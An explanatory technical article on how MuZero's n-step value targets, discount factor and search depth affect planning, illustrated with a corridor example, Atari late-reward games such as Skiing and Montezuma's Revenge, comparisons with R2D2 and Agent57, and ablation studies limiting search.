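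The rewards come from games in which MuZero chooses some of its actions at random. In board games it samples only the opening moves from the search's visit counts, but on Atari it samples every action this way. For the first half of training, the probability of each action is proportional to its visit count. After that, MuZero favours the most-visited action more strongly. If two actions received 60 and 40 percent of the simulations, the chance of choosing the more-visited one would rise from 60 percent to about 84 percent by the end of training. As in AlphaZero, the value estimates reflect this randomness.

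### Fifty simulations, five steps, ten rewards

Four numbers in MuZero's Atari setup could be mistaken for its planning horizon. The games run at 60 frames per second and MuZero makes one decision every four frames, so each number also corresponds to an amount of playing time.

| Setting | What it controls | Length of play |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulations | Leaves that the search evaluates for each decision | At most 3.3 seconds, if every simulation extended the same line |
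| K = 5 | Steps the model runs forward in a training example | 0.33 seconds |
| n = 10 | Observed rewards in the value target | 0.67 seconds |
| γ = 0.997 | Weight lost with each decision of delay | Discount horizon of 22 seconds |

MuZero can search deeper than the K = 5 steps it is unrolled for in training, because it can apply the dynamics function as often as a line requires. Schrittwieser and colleagues plotted the depths its searches reached against those five steps. In Go, the learned model remained useful with up to a hundred times the thinking time used in training, while on Atari extra simulations soon stopped helping.

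The discount horizon of 333 decisions covers 1,333 frames, or 22 seconds. A reward loses half its weight after 231 decisions, or about 15 seconds. After 1,000 decisions, a little over a minute, it keeps 5 percent of its weight. A reward at the end of a 30-minute game has practically no weight at the beginning.

Schrittwieser and colleagues took the discount of 0.997 from R2D2, the best Atari program before MuZero, because they preferred to reuse settings from earlier work. R2D2 is model-free, meaning it learns values directly and does not plan with a model. The choice is therefore weak evidence that 0.997 suits MuZero better than other values.

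The discount of 0.997 also makes MuZero's training target differ from its measured performance, which was the undiscounted total score. Suppose the program can have 100 points now or 190 points after 231 decisions, but not both. Waiting gives the higher score, but MuZero's target values the later reward at about 95, so a program with perfect estimates of that target takes the 100. Jiang and colleagues used small decision problems to show why a planner with an imperfect model may still do better with a lower discount factor than the one that defines its score.

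The way MuZero stores large values can shorten the effective planning horizon further. Atari scores range from single points to hundreds of thousands, so the network predicts a compressed version of the value,

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x| + 1} - 1\right) + 0.001\,x$$

and spreads it over 601 categories, one for each integer from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on category 3 and 0.7 on category 4.

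A bonus of 1,000 points that is 461 decisions away has a weight of a quarter, so it adds 250 to the value. In a game with no other rewards, the compressed target rises from 0 to 15.1. In a game that already pays 30 points per decision, the value is about 10,000 without the bonus, and the compressed target rises only from 109.0 to 110.5. A prediction error of one or two categories would hide the bonus in the second game and make little difference in the first. The search partly compensates by rescaling all values in the tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This makes a small difference between two actions count as much as a large one, but it does the same for small errors.

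### A reward at the end of a 200-step corridor

The ten-step window and the discount factor have different effects, as an example with a single distant reward shows. Suppose a corridor is 200 steps long and the only reward is 1, received on the last step. All value estimates start at zero, and the agent walks to the end in every episode. In each round of training, the network fits its targets exactly. For simplicity, the search value equals the network's own estimate.

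As in the fork, each round gives a positive value to ten more positions. In the first round, the position next to the reward gets a value of 1 and the position ten steps away gets 0.973. The starting position, 200 steps from the reward, gets its value of 0.997¹⁹⁹ = 0.55 in round 20.

After that nothing changes, because every estimate already equals the discounted reward. Other settings give the following results:

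| n | γ | Round in which the start first learns of the reward | Final value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.997 | 20 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 40 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

The number of steps n affects only how long the reward takes to influence the value of the starting state, while the discount γ affects only the final value. A program with a ten-step target can therefore have an effective planning horizon of hundreds of steps if training lasts long enough.

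Search can speed this up. If the search at t + 10 reaches three steps further and the model predicts the reward correctly, the reward can affect positions 13 steps back in each round, and it affects the value estimate at the start in round 16. The programs that generate games receive new parameters every 1,000 training steps, and the full run has a million steps, so there is time for many such rounds. Real training is less orderly because all positions share one network, so a change in one estimate can move the estimates for similar-looking positions before the chain reaches them, in the right direction or the wrong one. If the agent never reaches the reward, this process cannot start, which may be why MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

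With imperfect estimates, n does affect the final value. Suppose the network always learns a value 1 percent below its target. With n = 10, the value of the starting state depends on a chain of 20 estimates and settles at 0.45 instead of 0.55. With n = 5, the chain has 40 estimates and the value falls to 0.37. With n = 200, there is one estimate and the value is 0.54.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, use a general form of this argument in one of their proofs. If a value function differs from its own expected n-step targets by δ, its distance from the true values can be as large as

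$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma^n}$$

With γ = 0.997, the bound is 34δ for n = 10, 67δ for n = 5 and 333δ for n = 1. These are worst cases, in which all the errors have the same sign; errors that vary at random partly cancel. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which is one reason to pair bootstrapping with a discount.

A sum of 200 rewards usually varies much more from one game to the next than a sum of ten, because each observed reward depends on the actions the program happened to take, including its random ones. A 200-step target would also be available only after all 200 steps.

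### Positions the agent stops visiting

The corridor example assumes that the agent keeps walking the whole corridor. MuZero computes value targets only for positions in games it has played, which matters when a reward changes.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe a test with two exits. Initially, exit A pays 4 and exit B pays 2, so the agent should head for A from most positions. After training, the experimenters reduce A's reward to 1. From then on, the agent starts only in a small zone around A and can't leave it without ending the episode. A planner with a good model should now choose B from almost everywhere outside the zone, even though it has seen only the zone since the change.

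Wan and colleagues compared simple methods that store a separate value for each state. Two of them learned the same kind of one-step model and handled the original task about equally well. The one that updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step adapted to the new reward, but the one that updated only the agent's current state did not. MuZero had already failed an earlier version of the test. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to its value targets, which resemble those of the method that did not adapt.

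In the corridor, the equivalent change would be to cut the reward from 1 to 0.1 and restart every episode ten steps from the end. The value estimates for the last ten positions would drop. The estimate for the start would stay near 0.55 as long as the agent stayed away from it, unless training on other positions happened to change it through the shared network. A search from the start would not correct this unless it reached the last ten positions.

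### The same algorithm on board games

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on chess, shogi and Go. They kept the three functions and the five-step unroll but changed the value target.

| | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Value target | Final result of the game | Ten rewards plus a search value |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 |
| Unroll length K | 5 | 5 |
| Simulations per decision | 800 | 50 |
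| Reward prediction | Left out | Trained |
| When games reach the training process | At the end | In pieces of 200 decisions |

The board-game target is also an n-step return. MuZero treats the result as a reward of −1, 0 or +1 on the last move and extends the window to the end of the game, so the target includes no value estimate. With γ = 1, the target for every position is the final result, as in AlphaZero.

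With both programs using 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero's playing strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where its network was smaller (16 residual blocks compared with AlphaZero's 20). MuZero played this well even though its five-step unroll covers only about 3 percent of a typical Go game. At each of those steps, however, the value network learns to predict the result of the whole game.

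Measuring the effect of the value target would take an experiment on the same games with different targets, because the games and several other settings also differ in the comparison with Atari.

### Shorter targets for older games

The standard version of MuZero used 20 billion frames per Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. In the same paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that used 200 million frames per game. It learns more from each frame by searching stored positions again with the latest network. The new search results replace the old policy targets in 80 percent of updates.

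Reanalyze also changed the value target. It used five observed rewards instead of ten, and the estimate at the end came from a recent copy of the value network, without a search. Schrittwieser and colleagues made these and other adjustments mainly to reuse data more and to keep the value network from memorising it. Training drew each position twice on average, compared with 0.1 times in the standard version. Reanalyze reached a median score of 731 percent on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100. LASER, the best earlier program with the same amount of data, scored 431 percent.

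Value targets from old games can be off-policy, meaning they come from a player who acts differently from the one now in training. A shorter window reduces this problem. Suppose that eight steps after position t, a stored game contains a jump that lost the player a life, and the current program would no longer make that jump. With n = 10, the target for t includes the consequences of that jump, whereas with n = 5 it stops three steps earlier and uses a current estimate of the value from there.

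*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) examines how learning from an old player's games affects each of the three targets. The policy target is unaffected because the new search starts from the stored position and does not depend on what the old player did next. The reward target is also unaffected because it depends only on the position and the action, although the model can't learn about actions that the data never contains. The value target is affected because it adds up the old player's rewards.

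They still kept the five observed rewards and applied no correction. In their experiments, the benefit of real rewards seemed to outweigh the harm from old ones. They speculated that relying on estimates too early adds more error to a target than outdated rewards do.

One of their experiments also varied the unroll length while keeping n and γ fixed. The programs learned only from an older agent's recorded play on 46 Atari games, and all used five-step value targets. The policy network learned to copy the recorded actions. When the programs chose the action with the highest predicted value, the median normalised score was 92.2 with no model, 105.0 with a one-step unroll and 159.2 with five steps. Training on more unrolled steps therefore made the value estimates more useful for choosing actions. The scores for copying alone were 60.6, 61.4 and 54.0, so they did not improve with longer unrolls.

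### Targets in later versions of MuZero

Grimm and colleagues replaced the n-step target with a TD(λ) return, a weighted average of the targets for all values of n. The one-step target gets a weight of 1 − λ, and each longer one gets λ times the weight of the one before. With λ = 0.8, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, and the average window is five steps, the same length as Reanalyze's fixed window. They kept γ = 0.997 and K = 5 and cut the search to 25 simulations. Their appendix lists the change of target as an implementation detail and gives no reason for it.

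With a TD(λ) return, the reward's effect in the first round of the corridor example fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at ten steps. A position ten steps from the reward receives about 13 percent of its final value in that round, and a position 20 steps away receives about 1.4 percent. Later rounds add the rest. The final values are the same as before because γ is the same.

EfficientZero, the program in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), learns from only 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. It starts from a five-step target and uses fewer observed rewards when the data is older, a method called the dynamic horizon. It also runs a new search to estimate the value of the state after the last observed reward. In tests on several games, removing the dynamic horizon hurt performance more than removing the new search. Together, the two changes made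 little difference in games that EfficientZero could already solve, such as Breakout and Pong.

This seems to conflict with the finding that real rewards are worth keeping even when they are old, but the amounts of data differ greatly. With 100,000 decisions, the program improves quickly over a small set of games, so the early games soon become poor evidence about its current play. EfficientZero also applies the discount of 0.997 to each frame. A decision lasts four frames, so the discount per decision is 0.997⁴, or about 0.988, which gives a discount horizon of 84 decisions, less than 6 seconds. Two programs with a listed discount of 0.997 can therefore differ fourfold in how far ahead they count rewards.

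*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the method to continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint. It adds value estimates from searches in the learned model, so that older data remains useful even though a weaker player produced it. Predicted rewards then replace some of the recorded ones, which makes the target depend less on old behaviour and more on the model.

Other recent variants keep the original arrangement. *TransZero* (2025) changes the network so that the search can expand several parts of the tree at once, but it still uses the value estimate in place of long-term returns. *SkyNet* (2026), a version for games with hidden information and several players, trains its value network on n-step bootstrapped returns, as in standard MuZero.

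### What the learned model gets wrong

MuZero's loss evaluates the model only along the actions the program took. The search also considers other actions, and it can choose well only if the model predicts their consequences too.

Grimm and colleagues analysed this using value equivalence. A model is value equivalent for a policy if the policy earns the same return in the model as in the real environment, even if the model's states look nothing like the real ones. They proved, for a simplified version of MuZero and under a smoothness assumption, that reducing its loss also reduces a bound on the model's value error for one policy, the one MuZero plays. To guarantee that planning in the model finds the best policy, the model would have to give correct values for every deterministic policy. If the model undervalues the best policy, the planner may reject it.

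They tried to narrow this gap by storing past versions of the policy and value networks and training the model to predict their values too. On 57 Atari games with 500 million frames each, the change raised the median score, and a test across games gave p = 0.044. The effect varied a lot between games, with the score rising from about 27,500 to 141,700 in Seaquest but falling from about 79,400 to 54,100 in Wizard of Wor.

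In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured the errors directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the real total. They left out the value network, so the comparison tests the model's reward predictions over a few steps but not its long-range estimates.

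MuZero's learned model evaluated MuZero's own policy accurately over one or two steps. Its errors grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the unroll length used in training (ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

In all three environments, the model's errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. He and colleagues measured this by listing every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) from a sample of positions and ranking the sequences by how likely MuZero was to play them. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and searching deeper in a model won't find a better policy if the model doesn't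 predict a higher value for it.

To test what this means for planning, they replaced the value network at the leaves with simulated play inside the model and compared the result with the same search in the real environment. They ran each search twice, once guided by the policy network and once with all actions starting out equally likely. Without the guide, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guide and enough simulations, it beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the real environment did. In Breakout it didn't beat the policy network.

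These searches lack the value network that MuZero normally uses, and the agents had far less training than the ones with record Atari scores, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in those agents. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model made smaller errors when the policy network guided the search than when the search was unguided. AlphaZero's policy network saves time by steering the search towards promising moves, and this result suggests that MuZero's also keeps the search close to the kind of play that its model has learned to predict.

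## Atari games whose rewards come late

MuZero scored higher than a human tester in 51 of the 57 Atari games and lower in the other six. Four of those six, Skiing, Solaris, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, help to separate three possible causes of failure. The discount may give a late reward too little weight. The program may never reach the reward, which is a failure of exploration. Or it may receive the reward without learning which of its many earlier actions earned it (the credit assignment problem).

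Schrittwieser and colleagues' 2019 table compares MuZero with two model-free programs, Ape-X and R2D2. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X. Kapturowski's *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* introduced R2D2, whose network has a memory that carries information from one decision to the next. Each game began with a random number of idle actions, up to 30.

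| Game | Random play | Human | Ape-X | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −10,790 | −30,022 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,893 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,500 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

### Skiing: a cost that shrinks with delay

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates against the clock. The score is minus the time in hundredths of a second, and each missed gate adds five seconds, which lowers the score by 500 points. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward as arriving only at the end of the run and gives −3,272 as the best possible score.

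In Skiing, a 32.7-second run takes 491 decisions. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, a penalty applied at the finish has 23 percent of its full weight at the start, so a missed gate counts as 114 points instead of 500. Most runs by an untrained program are much slower, and on a two-minute run a missed gate counts as about 2 points.

The discount also reduces the penalty for time. Each extra decision lengthens a run of T decisions by a fraction 1/T, but reduces the weight of the final reward by 0.3 percent. Every run lasts at least 333 decisions, or 22 seconds, and beyond that length, extending a run lowers its discounted penalty. The table shows this penalty, as seen from the start, for runs without missed gates.

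| Length of run | Score | Discounted cost, γ = 0.997 | Discounted cost, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 seconds | −3,300 | 746 | 3,141 |
| 1 minute | −6,000 | 402 | 5,484 |
| 2 minutes | −12,000 | 54 | 10,023 |
| 5 minutes | −30,000 | 0.04 | 19,128 |

A discount of γ = 0.997 ranks the slowest run best, while γ = 0.9999 ranks the runs correctly. The problem at 0.997 remains even if the game subtracts points for time as it passes and applies only the gate penalties at the end. The skier then loses 6.7 points per decision, which adds up to a discounted loss of 2,222 points if the skier never finishes. Finishing is better only if the gate penalties total less than that, so a program that expects to miss five or more gates has a higher value target if it stays on the slope. With γ = 0.9999, finishing is better with up to 133 missed gates.

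Delaying would explain why MuZero did worse than random play, scoring −29,968 against about −17,000. Its score is equivalent to a five-minute run, but the published totals combine time and penalties, so they don't show whether MuZero delayed.

R2D2 used the same discount as MuZero but no search, and its score was within 0.2 percent of MuZero's, so search neither caused nor prevented the failure. Searching as far as the finish line wouldn't necessarily help either, because the search would add up the same discounted rewards and still favor delay.

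Ape-X's result makes it harder to explain the Skiing scores by the discount alone. Ape-X is based on DQN, an earlier DeepMind program whose standard discount is 0.99. If Ape-X kept that value, its discount horizon was 100 decisions, or less than 7 seconds, yet it had the best Skiing score of the three.

Ape-X's rewards also differed, because Horgan and colleagues clipped each one to the range from −1 to +1 during training. If the penalty arrives only at the end, every run gets a clipped reward of −1, however many gates the skier misses. If the skier instead loses points throughout the run, the clipped reward is −1 at every decision and the gate penalties nearly vanish, so the best policy is to ski straight to the bottom. A 33-second run that misses 15 gates scores −10,800, almost exactly Ape-X's result. That match may be a coincidence, but with either reward timing Ape-X could do better than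 MuZero without giving any more weight to the gates.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall: rewards the program never finds

In Montezuma's Revenge the player explores an underground maze, and hundreds of actions may pass before the first reward. A program that never reaches that reward learns values of zero, whether γ is 0.997, 0.9999 or 1.

The search then gives every action the same score, so it follows the policy network's probabilities, as AlphaZero's search does in won positions. MuZero's training gives no reward for entering a room the program hasn't seen.

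R2D2 scored 2,061 points with MuZero's discount, so the discount can't be the reason for MuZero's zero. A more likely reason is how the programs explore. Ape-X ran 360 copies of the game at once, and each copy took a fixed share of its actions at random, ranging from 40 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Horgan and colleagues argue that copies with few random actions get further into a game, while the others keep the program from settling on one way of playing. MuZero samples actions from its search's visit counts, so its play becomes less varied as the search concentrates on fewer actions.

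Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the programs from positions reached in human games. From these starts, MuZero averaged 57 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 25 for random play, 1,079 for Ape-X and 4,182 for the human. Its search and value network helped little even when a person had already played the opening.

In Pitfall, where the player can lose points as well as collect treasure, random play scores −229. MuZero and R2D2 scored 0 and Ape-X scored −1, so all three apparently learned to avoid losses but not to find treasure. From human starting positions, MuZero scored −801, worse than random play, which scored −349.

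In their 2021 paper on learning from stored games, Schrittwieser and colleagues propose two ways to get rare rewards into MuZero's training: adding demonstrations, such as games played by people, or searching the highest-scoring stored episodes again instead of the most recent ones. Either method would help ensure that some ten-step windows contain a reward. The paper's experiments covered other uses of stored games and did not test either proposal.

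### Agent57: using the score to choose the discount

Agent57 is a model-free DeepMind program that combines an exploration bonus with a choice of discount factors. It extends an earlier agent, Never Give Up (NGU), which receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Part of this bonus fades as situations repeat within one episode, and part fades over all of training.

The program learns 32 policies with one set of networks. Each policy has its own weight β on the novelty reward and its own discount factor γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999. Policies that pursue the game's score have high discount factors, while policies that explore a lot have low ones because novelty rewards are frequent. At γ = 0.9999 the discount horizon is 10,000 decisions, or 11 minutes of play.

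At the start of each episode, every copy of the program picks one of the 32 pairs and keeps it until the end. Half of the time it picks at random. Otherwise it takes the pair with the highest average score over its recent episodes, plus a bonus for pairs it has seldom tried. These scores are undiscounted, so the program can learn from a discounted target and still choose the discount that gives the best game score. MuZero keeps its discount at 0.997 regardless of the final score.

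Agent57 was the first program to beat the human scores in all 57 games. It scored −4,203 in Skiing, 44,200 in Solaris, 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 in Pitfall. In Skiing, it quickly settled on high-discount policies once it began to learn. In several other games, including Beam Rider and Crazy Climber, it started with exploratory, low-discount policies and later moved to higher discounts.

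Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human score. It took 78 billion frames, which is about 41 years of continuous play and almost four times MuZero's training data. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more from one episode to the next. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor called MEME. If the 200x speedup holds for Skiing, MEME would need about 390 million frames to pass the human score there. On Alien, MEME scored about 83,700 after one billion frames and Agent57 about 3,100.

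### Changing one setting at a time

Agent57 differs from MuZero in almost every way, so its scores alone don't show what the discount contributed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also changed individual parts of R2D2, which is a fairer test. Their baseline replaces R2D2's usual value target with Retrace, which uses recorded rewards but gives less weight to those that follow actions the current program would not take.

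| Program | Skiing | Solaris | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 with Retrace | −14,576 | 6,566 | 2,300 | 0 |
| Same, with γ = 0.9999 | −4,596 | 14,815 | 1,665 | 0 |
| Same, with memory trained over 160 steps instead of 80 | −10,784 | 52,501 | 567 | 0 |
| R2D2 with Retrace and a choice of discounts | −3,851 | 67,306 | 3,000 | 0 |
| NGU | −24,271 | 7,254 | 19,094 | 15,334 |
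| Agent57 | −4,203 | 44,200 | 9,352 | 18,756 |

Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 removed most of the gap to the human score in Skiing. The paper reports that this version beat the human, but its average in the table is slightly below the human score of −4,337, and scores vary by about 600 between runs. The same change didn't improve scores in Pitfall or Montezuma's Revenge. NGU's novelty reward led to high scores in both of those games, but NGU did worse than random play in Skiing.

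Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that using a discount of 0.9999 for every game made training very unstable and lowered the final scores. The version that chooses among discounts avoids this, and it beat the human in Skiing without a novelty reward.

Solaris fits neither explanation well. The higher discount roughly doubled the average score, but the results varied by more than 11,000 points between runs. Training the network's memory over 160 steps at a time, about 11 seconds of play, raised the score eightfold. The longer window also lets the value target include more recorded rewards, but Retrace multiplies the weight by at most 0.95 at each step, so anything more than 80 steps ahead counts for less than 2 percent of its full weight. The gain therefore probably came from better use of the memory, which helps the program connect a reward with something it saw earlier.

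MuZero has no such memory and sees only the last 32 screens, about two seconds. This may have contributed to its score of 57 in Solaris, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ape-X has no memory either and scored 2,893. MuZero scored 2,108 from human starting positions, about the same as random play at 2,047. The cause of its failure in Solaris is unclear.

Comparing scores across papers requires extra caution. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran the original R2D2 on Skiing, it scored −17,798, far better than the −30,022 listed for R2D2 in MuZero's table. They report the highest score reached during training, so an agent that started near random play and then got worse would still have a reported score near −17,000. They ran most of their variants only three times.

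The evidence that the discount matters in Skiing is strong for R2D2, because one version changed only that setting. The evidence for MuZero is indirect, because it comes from MuZero using the same discount as standard R2D2 and getting nearly the same score. None of these experiments retrained MuZero with γ = 0.9999. A higher discount would make MuZero's ten-step targets more sensitive to errors in the estimates they build on, so it might not produce the same improvement.

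## Experiments that limit or remove the search

The late-reward games test the discount but provide little evidence about search depth. Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind kept the discount and the form of the value target fixed for each task, limited how deep MuZero could search, and measured the effect on the score.

The experiments used eight tasks. Two are Atari games: Ms. Pacman, and Hero, in which the player guides a character through a mine. Minipacman is a small version of Ms. Pacman with a new maze in every game. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Another task is Go on a 9×9 board. The other three are simulated control problems: balancing a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), making a cheetah-like figure run (Cheetah) and making a human-like figure stand up (Humanoid).

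### A cap on the depth of the tree

Hamrick and colleagues capped the tree at a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5, or left it unlimited. When a simulation reaches the cap, it stops and backs up the value network's estimate for that position. The number of simulations stays the same, so a shallower search covers fewer positions. With a cap of 1, the search looks only one move ahead, which would be optimal if the values were exact.

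The search ran only during training, where it chose the agent's actions and produced the targets for the policy network. After training, the policy network played without search. The results therefore show how the depth of the training search affects the learned policy, not how well an agent plays with a two-move search.

Search depth made little difference in most tasks. Even in Go and Sokoban, where Hamrick and colleagues had expected deep search to help most, agents trained with search depth capped at 2 reached what they call reasonable performance. In Go, a depth of 2 covers one move and the opponent's reply.

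With so low a cap, what the search can take into account depends mostly on the discount and the value target, which differ between tasks:

| Task | γ | Discount horizon (decisions) | Observed rewards in the target (n) | Rank correlation between depth and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minipacman | 0.97 | 33 | 10 | −0.88 |
| Sokoban | 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.995 | 200 | 10 | 0.52 |
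| Hero | 0.995 | 200 | 10 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Acrobot | 0.995 | 200 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Cheetah | 0.995 | 200 | 50 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Humanoid | 0.995 | 200 | 30 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| 9×9 Go | 1 | unlimited | all, weighted by λ = 0.99 | 0.96 |

In Ms. Pacman, two decisions last about an eighth of a second, while the discount horizon of 200 decisions lasts 13 seconds. In Sokoban, a reward 50 moves away keeps 61 percent of its weight, so a two-move search can reject a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable if the value network has learned to assign low values to such positions.

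The Go agent plays both sides. Its discount factor is −1, which reverses the sign at each move, as AlphaZero's backup does, without shrinking the result. Its value target is a TD(λ) return like the one Grimm and colleagues used on Atari. With λ = 0.99 and 50 moves left, 61 percent of the target comes directly from the final result and the rest comes from value estimates for the positions in between.

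A rank correlation of 1 would mean that scores always rose with depth, and −1 that they always fell. The correlation measures how consistently scores rise or fall, not by how much, so Go can have a correlation of 0.96 even though a cap of 2 already gives reasonable play.

Agents gained most regularly from deeper trees in Go, which has no discounting, and got worse with depth in Minipacman, which has the shortest discount horizon. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a far-reaching value target could fully replace a deep search. Eight such different tasks can't establish a trend, and there are other explanations. For example, Minipacman's ghosts move partly at random, while MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action, so long planned sequences may drift away from anything that could happen. The effect of depth also differs among the five tasks with γ = 0.995, so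 the discount alone doesn't determine where depth helps.

The experiment is also limited as a comparison of value targets and search depth, because Hamrick and colleagues varied depth but never compared different targets within a task. Capping the depth affects the target too, because the value estimate at the end of the n observed rewards comes from the search. The agents also trained for less time than the record-setting ones. On Atari they had 150,000 training steps instead of a million, and the full version scored about 45,300 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 243,400 for the original MuZero. Depth might matter more or less to a stronger agent.

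### Simpler searches and smaller ones

Two further experiments kept the depth unlimited and simplified the search in other ways. In one, the search used the usual selection rule only down to a certain depth, then sampled moves from the policy network's probabilities. When the rule applies only at the root, the search tries each first move and follows it with sampled play, so it hardly needs a tree. The change had no detectable effect in any task except Go, where the correlation was only marginally significant (0.52, p = 0.06).

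The other experiment varied the number of simulations during training. More simulations improved results in every task up to a point, but in many tasks too many made them worse. An agent could learn Ms. Pacman well with two simulations per decision, while Go agents learned nothing with few simulations. Visit counts are a poor training target when there are so few simulations, so Hamrick and colleagues replaced them with a formula that raises the probability of actions with high search values.

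Schrittwieser and colleagues had found something similar in their original MuZero paper. They trained agents on Ms. Pacman with different numbers of simulations and tested them all with 50. An agent trained with six simulations still learned an effective policy and improved quickly, although six simulations are too few to cover the game's eight possible actions. Agents trained with more simulations scored much higher.

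Repetition may explain why such small searches work in training. If a shallow search picks a slightly better action than the policy network would, training moves the network towards that action. The next search starts from the improved network and improves on it again. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, these gains can produce a policy that no single short search could have found, just as ten-step targets carried a reward back through a 200-step corridor.

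### Search for training data and search for targets

The search does several jobs in MuZero, and Hamrick and colleagues separated them. It supplies the policy targets, it chooses the actions that produce the training data, and it chooses the actions when the finished agent plays. They built five variants that use deep search for different combinations of these jobs and one-step search or the policy network for the rest. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100 percent. The medians over the eight tasks were:

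| Variant | Deep search for policy targets | Deep search for choosing actions in training | Search in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn + Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Using deep search only to compute the targets adds 22 percentage points to the one-step variant, and using it only to generate the data adds 20. Using it for both adds 44, close to the sum, and a statistical test showed no sign that either use changes the benefit of the other.

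The one-step variant is the closest of the five to an agent without a model, and MuZero still learned enough with hardly any search to reach a median score of 46.7 percent. This may understate what a one-step search can do, because the variant's model was also unrolled for only one step in training, while the other variants' models were unrolled for five. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' work with stored games, a longer unroll alone improved the value estimates considerably.

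The medians hide large differences between the tasks. The table starts with the tasks in which the agent most needed search in the final test:

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn + Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
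| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |

In Acrobot, an agent that used search only to compute its training targets learned nothing. Rewards are sparse, and an agent can't learn from a reward that its own play never reaches, however good the search behind its targets. Using search to choose actions during training raised the score to 27.7 percent. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct the observations, the agent that used search only for targets did start to collect reward, which suggests that its ordinary model had been too poor to help.

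In Sokoban, by contrast, an agent that chose its training actions by deep search but learned from one-step targets solved no puzzles. This makes it hard to claim simply that depth is unimportant, although the result with a cap of 2 suggests that a second step recovers much of the lost performance.

The difference between the last column and 100 percent is the effect of removing the search only in the final test. This effect was small in most tasks but large in Go and Acrobot. The Go agent won 72 percent of its games against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level, while the same kind of agent won 40 percent without search. In Acrobot, the median score fell from 620 to 203.

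### Adding search to a finished agent

Schrittwieser and colleagues instead gave a trained MuZero more time to search. In Go, it kept getting stronger up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and it kept pace with AlphaZero throughout.

On Atari, MuZero gained little from searching more than 50 simulations per move. Its mean score over the 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then fell a little. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means simply playing the action the policy network rates highest. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the model was less accurate on Atari than in Go.

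Hamrick and colleagues' results cast some doubt on model error as the main reason. They took trained agents for all the tasks except Go and let them search with up to 625 simulations. With the learned model, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the ordinary search. With the real simulator, searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations improved on the ordinary agent by a median of only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman the simulator more than doubled the score, but it also gave the agent information that no player has, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

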